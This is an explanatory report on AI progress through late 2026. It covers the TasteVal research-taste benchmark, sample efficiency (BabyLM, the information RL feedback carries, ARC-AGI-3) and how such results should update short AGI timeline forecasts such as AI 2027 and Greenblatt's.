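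### Testing models as experimenters

Experiments in AI research are an intermediate case. No proof checker can determine which experiment a researcher should run, but the result can usually be scored. *TasteVal* (October 2026) uses these scores to measure "experimental research taste", or how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results.

The model under test acts as a researcher. It reads the task, describes an experiment in ordinary language and sends the description to a separate coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without being told whether a person or a model designed the experiment. The model under test then plans the next experiment. Since every model tested uses the same coding agent, differences in their own coding ability should have little effect on the score.

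The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They are secret, but a published example shows what they are like. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The coding agent trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text in all nine languages.

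Each run is limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 made six attempts at each task. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits after spending 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

*TasteVal* has two measures. The performance multiplier compares final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

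| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much chip time as the best human attempts. The 95% interval for its multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

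The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

### How the test finds a break

*TasteVal* looks for a break with a Chow test, which asks whether two separate lines fit the data so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation. Working with the logarithm of the multiplier, the test calculates the following for each possible break date:

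F = (reduction in squared error ÷ 2) ÷ (squared error that remains ÷ (n − 4))

Here n is the number of models. The 2 is how many adjustable numbers a second line adds, a level and a slope, and the 4 is the total for both lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so only a large F is evidence for two lines over one.

The trend uses the 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. A single line leaves 18% of the variation in the compute multiplier unexplained, and the best pair of lines leaves 4% (F = 26.5, from unrounded figures). The best-fitting date for the break between the two lines is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

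Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a large F more likely to occur by chance. To allow for this, *TasteVal* generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and searched each in the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as large as the one in the real data. For the performance multiplier, the largest F was 7.2, and 12% of the artificial series produced one at least as large.

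The break in the compute multiplier is well supported. It remains when the two lines have to meet, and in most resampled versions of the data it remains without the two newest models. Its date is less certain. Only 48% of resampled versions put it exactly at GPT-5.2, though most of the others put it at a nearby release. The earlier rate is the least certain, since it is estimated from six models and its 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 54 months.

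Some of the later growth may come from longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, and most of the newest models ran at their highest setting. But even the lower figure is twice GPT-5.2's, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Why final scores did not speed up

The two measures probably disagree because a researcher's experiments usually bring large improvements early and small ones later. In this invented example, an expert's score rises quickly at first and reaches 1.00 after 40 hours.

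| Model's final score | Hours the expert needed to reach it | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1 |

The compute multiplier doubles from each row to the next, while the final score rises by 21%, then 12%, then 5%. Near the expert's level, a small improvement in the score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

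The real results look similar. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose about eightfold. The two measures also move closer together when *TasteVal* cuts the runs short, before returns have diminished as much. The compute multiplier then doubles more slowly after the break, and the performance multiplier doubles faster.

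The December break is therefore partly a result of the units. It matters for the speed of AI research, where chip time is expensive, but it is much weaker evidence that models suddenly became able to find solutions that had been out of reach. Final scores would show that more directly, and they may still contain a smaller break. Their largest F also occurred on 11 December 2025, and their doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months.

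### How original the experiments were

*TasteVal* also tested how much models depend on a clear score by hiding the scoring method and all scores from the researcher in altered versions of four tasks. The compute multiplier fell by about half for Claude Opus 5 and slightly more for Opus 4.5, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The drops were similar, so they give no sign of the slower progress on hidden-score tasks that Marcus's argument would suggest, though two models are too few to rule it out.

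To measure originality, *TasteVal* had a language model with web access sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions adjust a standard recipe, "composed" ones combine published methods, "modified" ones change the structure of a method, and "invented" ones contain a part not found in the literature. Weaker runs mostly produced tuned solutions, while stronger runs mostly produced composed ones. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

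This fits the view that models make progress by combining what is already known. But none of the human experts' solutions was invented either (20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so a lack of invention does not distinguish models from people on these tasks. The strongest experts did have better experimental habits. They first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

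## Sample efficiency compared with humans

Critics in 2025 also said that language models need far more experience than people to learn the same thing. Sample efficiency can refer to how much text a model needs in pretraining, how many attempts it needs in reinforcement learning, or how many examples it needs to work out an unfamiliar task. In 2026 models were still trained on far more text than a child hears and got little information from each reinforcement learning attempt. But the best of them needed fewer moves than a typical person to solve unfamiliar puzzle games.

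### How much language a child hears

According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 trained on about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child heard.

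Published estimates of the data gap between humans and language models vary. Trhlik and colleagues call it "three to four orders of magnitude", though their own figures imply a larger gap. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 to 10 trillion for modern models, a gap of between 10,000-fold and a million-fold. The gap also depends on the model. BERT, a Google model from 2018, trained on about 3 billion tokens, about 20 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

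Comparing word counts leaves out what evolution contributed. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from the speech around them unless inborn constraints ruled out most possible grammars. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to store trillions of words. If evolution explains much of the gap, it must mainly have given children a better way of learning.

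Children also see what people are talking about, follow their gestures and find out what happens when they drop a cup. Comparing only word counts makes children look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out this other input and how much more the model knows about subjects such as law, chemistry and programming. A fairer test is to train a model on about as much language as a child gets and check what it learns.

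### What models learn from a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, teams train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The supplied text includes conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams may use their own text instead.

The first two editions let a model reread its text any number of times. One early entry read it 1,500 times, or about 150 billion words in total. The organisers argued that people also revisit their memories. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) objects that this assumes a lot about human memory without evidence. Since 2025 the rules have limited models to ten passes, so a model with 100 million words can read at most a billion in total.

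The most successful method changes what the model predicts. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT-style models fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained on both tasks. The 2025 winners built on it by hiding easy words less often, so that more of the training went into hard ones. Ordering the training text from simple to complex, roughly as children encounter it, did not reliably help.

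These models learn a lot of grammar. The main test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

| | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | about 90% |
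| Adults' combined judgement | 96% |

Training on ten times as much text added only five points. Models also do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite to argue that grammar must be partly inborn. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. Models hardly beat guessing at forming questions, whatever text they were trained on. By contrast, children seem to process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

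Knowledge of the world is weaker still. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard at home. Trained on about 142,000 tokens, the average for one family, a small GPT-2 model scored 55% on a grammar test where guessing gets 50%. Trained on all 20 families' speech, 2.8 million tokens, it scored 67%. Its score on basic world knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

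More text does not clearly fix this. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 2026. They scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would get 37.5%. They also did badly at tracking objects. If a character moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model may still place it in the drawer, because keys and drawers often appear together in ordinary text. The best entry got 29% of such questions right.

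Text may be a poor way to learn such things. A toddler learns that a dropped cup falls without being told. Feng and colleagues found that models learned more about meaning and the world from simple dialogues written by GPT-4 than from real family speech, perhaps because the dialogues state more of this explicitly. But GPT-4 could write them only because it had been trained on trillions of words.

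### Two readings of the BabyLM results

Demski once thought that language models would always need more data than people, because they have to memorise many cases where a person learns one general rule. He changed his mind after BabyLM, a competition to train models on a human amount of text. In his 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen, he said that small design changes and repeated training on the same text had brought these models to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which his old view implied was impossible. Because the teams had small budgets, he thought a much larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. On this view, the gap with humans remains because developers have found it easier to collect more text.

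Benson-Tilsen replied, "so it does much worse, you're saying?" GPT-2 was far below the models of 2025, and he saw no reason to assume that the same methods would bring a model up to their level. He meant his earlier prediction about training on 300 times less data to express a stricter claim. He doubts that a model could match the leading models of 2025 after reading ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by 40. If that person has read 1,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would get a billion words, about 1/11,000 of what Llama 3 was trained on.

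The results refute the view Demski abandoned. They also show that developers can sometimes make up for less text with more computation. The BabyLM entry that was trained on its text 1,500 times took about as much computing time as BERT and did at least as well with less than a twentieth of the text.

His expectation that the method will scale has less support. No later winner in the review by Bazin and colleagues beat GPT-BERT's 2024 score on BLiMP. The leading 10-million-word entries of September 2026 scored between 67% and 73%, against GPT-BERT's 81%. The ten-pass limit probably explains part of that drop, and the scores may not be fully comparable. But if the limit is the reason, the earlier models' efficiency depended on repeating the same text far more times than any child could read it.

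An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind the top entry in September, from reading the literature to designing the experiments. The entry scored 42.25 overall, 0.45 points more than the best entry from any other team. AI can evidently search for more efficient training methods, as Demski expected, but this improvement was small.

### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning is inefficient in another way. After a long attempt at a task, the model may learn only whether it passed or failed. The information in that result, measured in bits, depends on the chance of success, p:

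information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives, on average, one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Training a model to be highly reliable is especially slow because nearly every result is the expected one and so provides little information.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Pretraining provides far more. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token it predicts. Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits per token once it has become good at prediction.

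| Training | Tokens per result | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, later stages | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Long reasoning on a contest problem | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| A software task of an hour or more | perhaps 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation. The gap widens as developers train on longer tasks. A person who spends a day on a failed repair learns more than the one bit of whether the repair worked, because the error messages and the colleague who spots the fault show what to do differently.

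These are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining data, and much of that information is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment. By contrast, knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

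A few bits of feedback can also improve a model a lot if it already has the skill. Picking the best of 1,000 approaches it learned in pretraining takes only about 10 bits in principle, though more in practice because one success may be luck. Teaching it a language from scratch with only pass-or-fail feedback would take vastly more. This may be why RLVR works so well despite its inefficiency, since short runs seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable.

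Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning builds strong skills in a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at Go and Atari games, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. By contrast, pretraining on general text improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. Ord expects fewer such untargeted improvements as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which would fit Leech's view that the gains of 2025 were narrow.

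In a follow-up, *How well does RL scale?*, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there was little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching any given ability falls quickly. Ord's estimate combines several rough conversion rates, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but the argument about information does not depend on it.

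### Learning an unfamiliar puzzle

Neither comparison covers how a trained model handles unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of this that people can solve without special training. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules often combine several steps, and people take about five minutes per task on average.

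ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any commercial model, at 37.6%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

Some of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of grid puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. In a test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's own colour code does. A model with that background is not really learning the puzzle from three examples.

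ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, uses a few keys or a cursor, and must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

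The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Testers stop the run at 100 actions in this example. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn only a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

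*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't penalize thinking. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, regardless of how much computation goes into each move.

### Standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize now runs the test in two ways. In the standard setup, the software discards the model's private reasoning after each move and passes on only the notes the model wrote. In the adapted setup, the developer's own system keeps the reasoning from move to move and condenses it when it gets too long. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both setups.

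| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

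July's 7.8% and September's 99.9% aren't directly comparable because they came from different setups. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already shown in July how much the setup affects scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects for the same reason to OpenAI's reliance on the higher score at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But the scores in the standard column alone still rise from under 1% to about 70% in eight months.

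Memory seems to have made more difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning setting turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best score in the standard setup at any reasoning setting. The adapted setup is arguably closer to the human test, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and it tests whether a model selects useful information to write down.

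In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. However, the model's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

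Developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation keeps most of its games secret and made them work differently from the public ones, so such training would be less useful, but it could still help. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most work. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that a model whose training was extremely inefficient can later learn some new things from very little experience.

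### Whether the training gap matters

Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion a year later. The leading developers rarely publish figures for newer models, so there is no public evidence that the gap with children narrowed by 2025. A model could also become more efficient by learning more from the same text, which the published totals don't measure.

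Critics in 2025 were right that the models of the time had trouble learning new tasks. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 that year may have come partly from practice, and the best models of early 2026 could hardly play ARC-AGI-3 at all. Within six months, however, this limit no longer held for games of this kind.

For many purposes, inefficient training only costs money. A developer can train a model once and run many copies of it, while each person has to learn separately. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Divided among a million copies, that is 15 million tokens each, about as much language as a child hears in a year and a half. Sharing one training run this way makes up for the inefficiency when many users need the knowledge and many people have written about it, as with Python programming.

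Using more data to make up for low sample efficiency does not work where little text exists. A rare language or a new field of research may have only a few million words in total. Demski expects developers to turn to methods like BabyLM's as they run out of data. Such methods would help most if they worked on a model already trained on all other available text, but BabyLM does not test whether they do.

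### Learning on the job

Both problems arise when a model has to learn a particular job. What an employee learns about one company's customers, habits and past mistakes is of little use elsewhere, so a developer cannot spread the cost of teaching it to a model over a million copies. The company may also produce only a few examples of each kind for the model to learn from. This is why Patel's argument about AGI depends on whether models can learn at work.

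A model can learn without any change to its weights if it keeps what it learns in its context window or in notes. Demski expected this kind of learning to keep improving as context windows grew and models got better at reasoning. Results from the games support his expectation over short periods. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for a game's rules and object positions, and used it to plan several moves ahead.

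Work lasts much longer than a game that most people can finish within 20 minutes. An employee who reads, hears and writes 40,000 words a day, or about 53,000 tokens, would fill a million-token window in 19 working days. After that, the model can keep only some of the information, and often has to select it before it is clear what will matter. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes, even in games with simple rules.

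The other way is to train the model further on its experience. Pass-or-fail rewards would be far too slow, because a project that takes a month gives at most one bit of information, or 12 bits a year. Training the model to predict the record of its work would provide far more, perhaps 160,000 bits a day at 3 bits per token, though much of that would be useless detail, such as the wording of an old email.

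Further training can also damage what a model already knows, whereas employers expect people to learn a new filing system without forgetting how to write reports. Yang and colleagues found that training a small model on one kind of relation could weaken its general language ability. In some controlled tasks, a model regained its performance on familiar examples but could no longer apply the same skill to new names.

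Benson-Tilsen doubts that continued training would be enough even if it did no damage. He thinks models trained in the current way would still be slow to form new concepts and revise old ones, which people do quickly. Yang and colleagues' results can't settle this because they studied small models, and larger models generally learn more from the same data.

Evidence from real work is thin and less encouraging than evidence from games. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart for Epoch AI despite having plenty of examples. A model playing a game finds out within a few moves whether it has understood the rules, but in an office it may have to learn from a colleague's brief comment weeks later. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Epoch's tasks measure whether a model makes fewer mistakes in its tenth week of work than in its first.

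## What the record does to short-timeline forecasts

A result supports a forecast only if it was more probable under that forecast than under its rivals. Critics such as Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen also expected models to keep improving at many tasks, so better models are not necessarily evidence for AGI by 2030.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

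new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

Suppose an observer gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. The chances in the middle columns are invented.

| Result | Chance if AGI is coming by 2030 | Chance if it is not | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better coding scores | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| AI doubles the speed of AI research by the end of 2026 | 60% | 10% | 72% |
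| No such doubling | 40% | 90% | 16% |

Better coding scores add only three points to the forecast, however impressive they are, because both sides expected them. Only one side expected the doubling, so it moves the forecast a long way. A forecaster who would count the doubling as strong support must also lower the forecast sharply if it doesn't happen.

The coding scores of 2023 to 2025 were mostly the kind both sides expected. The long software tasks that models completed in 2026 count against Ruthenis's view that agents would break down on large projects, but hardly against Benson-Tilsen's view.

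Counting every test separately would exaggerate the support for short timelines, because coding scores tend to rise together when a developer improves its training. Ten independent results as weak as the coding scores in the table would raise a 30% probability to 58%, but ten coding scores may provide little more evidence than one.

### Forecasts from 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known short-timeline forecast, came out on 3 April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. This is consistent, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year a lower chance, and still think AGI will probably come after 2027.

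| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 2027 the likeliest year, medians later | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work |
| Demski, 2025 | About 50% by 2029 and 60% by 2030 | AI that does almost anything better than people |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Under 4% by 2030 | AI that can originate ideas, from the AI companies' current work |
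| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 | AI that can do all AI research and development |

By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski's estimate for 2030 started at 60% and fell to about 30% during their exchange. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate was 4%. A 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2, and a 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so to bring Benson-Tilsen up to 60%, a result would have to be 36 times as likely if Demski was right as if he was wrong. Even to bring him up to 30%, it would have to be about ten times as likely, and no coding benchmark provides evidence nearly that strong.

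### How the predictions in *AI 2027* turned out

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, concluded in February that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%.

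The scenario placed the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 and 33 months become about 32 and 51, so the jump would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved their 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

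| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is weak evidence against the scenario, because other forecasters made the same mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that people in a forecasting survey expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, where it was nearly right about OpenAI, while the survey's forecasters expected only about half of what the AI companies earned. But revenue shows that customers find the models useful, not that AGI is close.

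The 65% figure depends partly on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the figure is averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. For the 80% time horizon, the pace was 66% when measured against the originally published graph and 104% when measured against a central run of the forecasting model. The graph contained an error and showed a faster rise than that run.

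None of this tests the most disputed part of the scenario, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The authors judged that the speed-up was behind schedule at the end of 2025, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025.

### Three revisions in eight months

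*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports forecasts that moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The forecasts are for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The table shows the median dates.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
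| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements caused much of the April change. METR's newer task suite showed a faster trend, and the latest models kept up with it, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He based this second change on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and with doublings every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

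By August the forecasters preferred a method that does not use time horizons. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and assumes that the amount by which this speed-up exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the speed-up of an Automated Coder at 20 times. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The method's weak point is its starting value, which Kokotajlo thought could be as low as 1.04. The higher estimates came partly from surveys of Anthropic's own staff.

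Medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

### Greenblatt's extrapolation

Greenblatt revised his forecast on 20 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. At the start of that year he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

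He had thought a very rapid rise in 2025 was plausible, and it did not happen. He lowered his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, which cuts the odds roughly in half. This implies that he thought the year's results were about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 than if it was not. The results hardly changed his forecast for 2033. Steady progress made a sudden jump less likely, but it also made a stall soon after GPT-4 less likely.

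Greenblatt then asked when a model would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes, which is 400 times as long:

log₂(10,000 ÷ 25) = log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 doublings

Greenblatt expected each doubling to take about 170 days, which puts a one-month horizon four years away, in August 2029. The date would be September 2030 if each doubling took seven months, and July 2028 if it took four. To reach a one-month horizon by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double about every 100 days (his figure was 96), and he gave that a 25% chance.

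If GPT-5's true horizon was half or twice as long as estimated, the date moves by only the length of one doubling. The calculation depends much more on the assumption that doublings will keep taking the same time for years. Greenblatt was not confident about this, since growth in computing would probably slow near the end of the period. The calculation also assumes that someone could build month-long tasks similar to METR's, and that we could judge from a model's success on them what it could do in a real job.

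Doublings could also speed up. People seem to use the same skills on projects lasting several years as on those lasting several months, so a model that masters the shorter projects may soon manage the longer ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 170 days, the one-month horizon is 2.8 years away instead of four. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that this effect would halve the average doubling time before models reached one month. He put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35% and called this one of their two biggest disagreements.

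The other was how much work remains after that point. Greenblatt guessed that it would take about two more years to automate research engineering, and then between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. Counting from August 2029, AI research would be fully automated between late 2031 and early 2033.

So far, models' time horizons have doubled faster than his 170-day rate. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, or about 3.2 hours, 5.7 doublings remained. At 170 days each, they would take until January 2029, seven months earlier than in the original calculation. Part of that gain comes from METR's change of task suite.

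### Why a break in trend is neither necessary nor sufficient

The same calculation shows that a forecast may depend very little on whether the trend broke. The table starts from GPT-5 and gives the year in which models would reach each 80% horizon.

| Horizon that a forecaster thinks is enough | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2030 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2032 | 2029 |
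| Three working years | 2033 | 2030 |

METR's long-run trend since 2019 has the time horizon of frontier models doubling every seven months. Someone who thinks a one-month horizon is enough for AGI can therefore expect it around 2030 without any break from trend, and someone who accepts the faster trend but thinks a three-year horizon is necessary gets the same date. Kokotajlo lowered his own requirement from three years to one in a single update, so forecasters are at least as unsure about the threshold as about the growth rate.

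A break from trend also might not lead to AGI. Epoch AI found faster growth on three of its four measures, and *METR Time Horizons* argues that such a trend must have at least one of three outcomes: models will reach the top of the benchmarks without being AGI, the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks the necessary ideas are still missing, would choose the first.

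### Putting *TasteVal*'s trend into a forecasting model

Forecasts that expect AI to speed up AI research need an estimate of how quickly models gain research judgment. Forecasters had to guess this rate until 2026, when *TasteVal* measured it by comparing models with human experts at designing experiments. The paper then tried its measurement in the AI Futures Model, the simulation that Kokotajlo and Lifland use.

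The simulation links judgment to general ability, so *TasteVal* plotted its compute multiplier against Epoch's index. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier had doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling about every 8 points. Over a 20-point rise, judgment improves about 20-fold at the rate *TasteVal* found since GPT-5.2 and about sixfold at Kokotajlo's.

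| | Kokotajlo's assumption | *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 (2030.5) | late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Chance that better judgment alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last | 51% | 88% |

These figures come from 10,000 simulated futures and hold only under four conditions. The trend since December 2025 has to continue. The parts of judgment that *TasteVal* does not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, have to improve just as fast. Kokotajlo's other settings from August 2026 have to be right. And progress on small, clearly scored tasks that use a single chip has to carry over to the huge training runs at the leading companies. *TasteVal* calls the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

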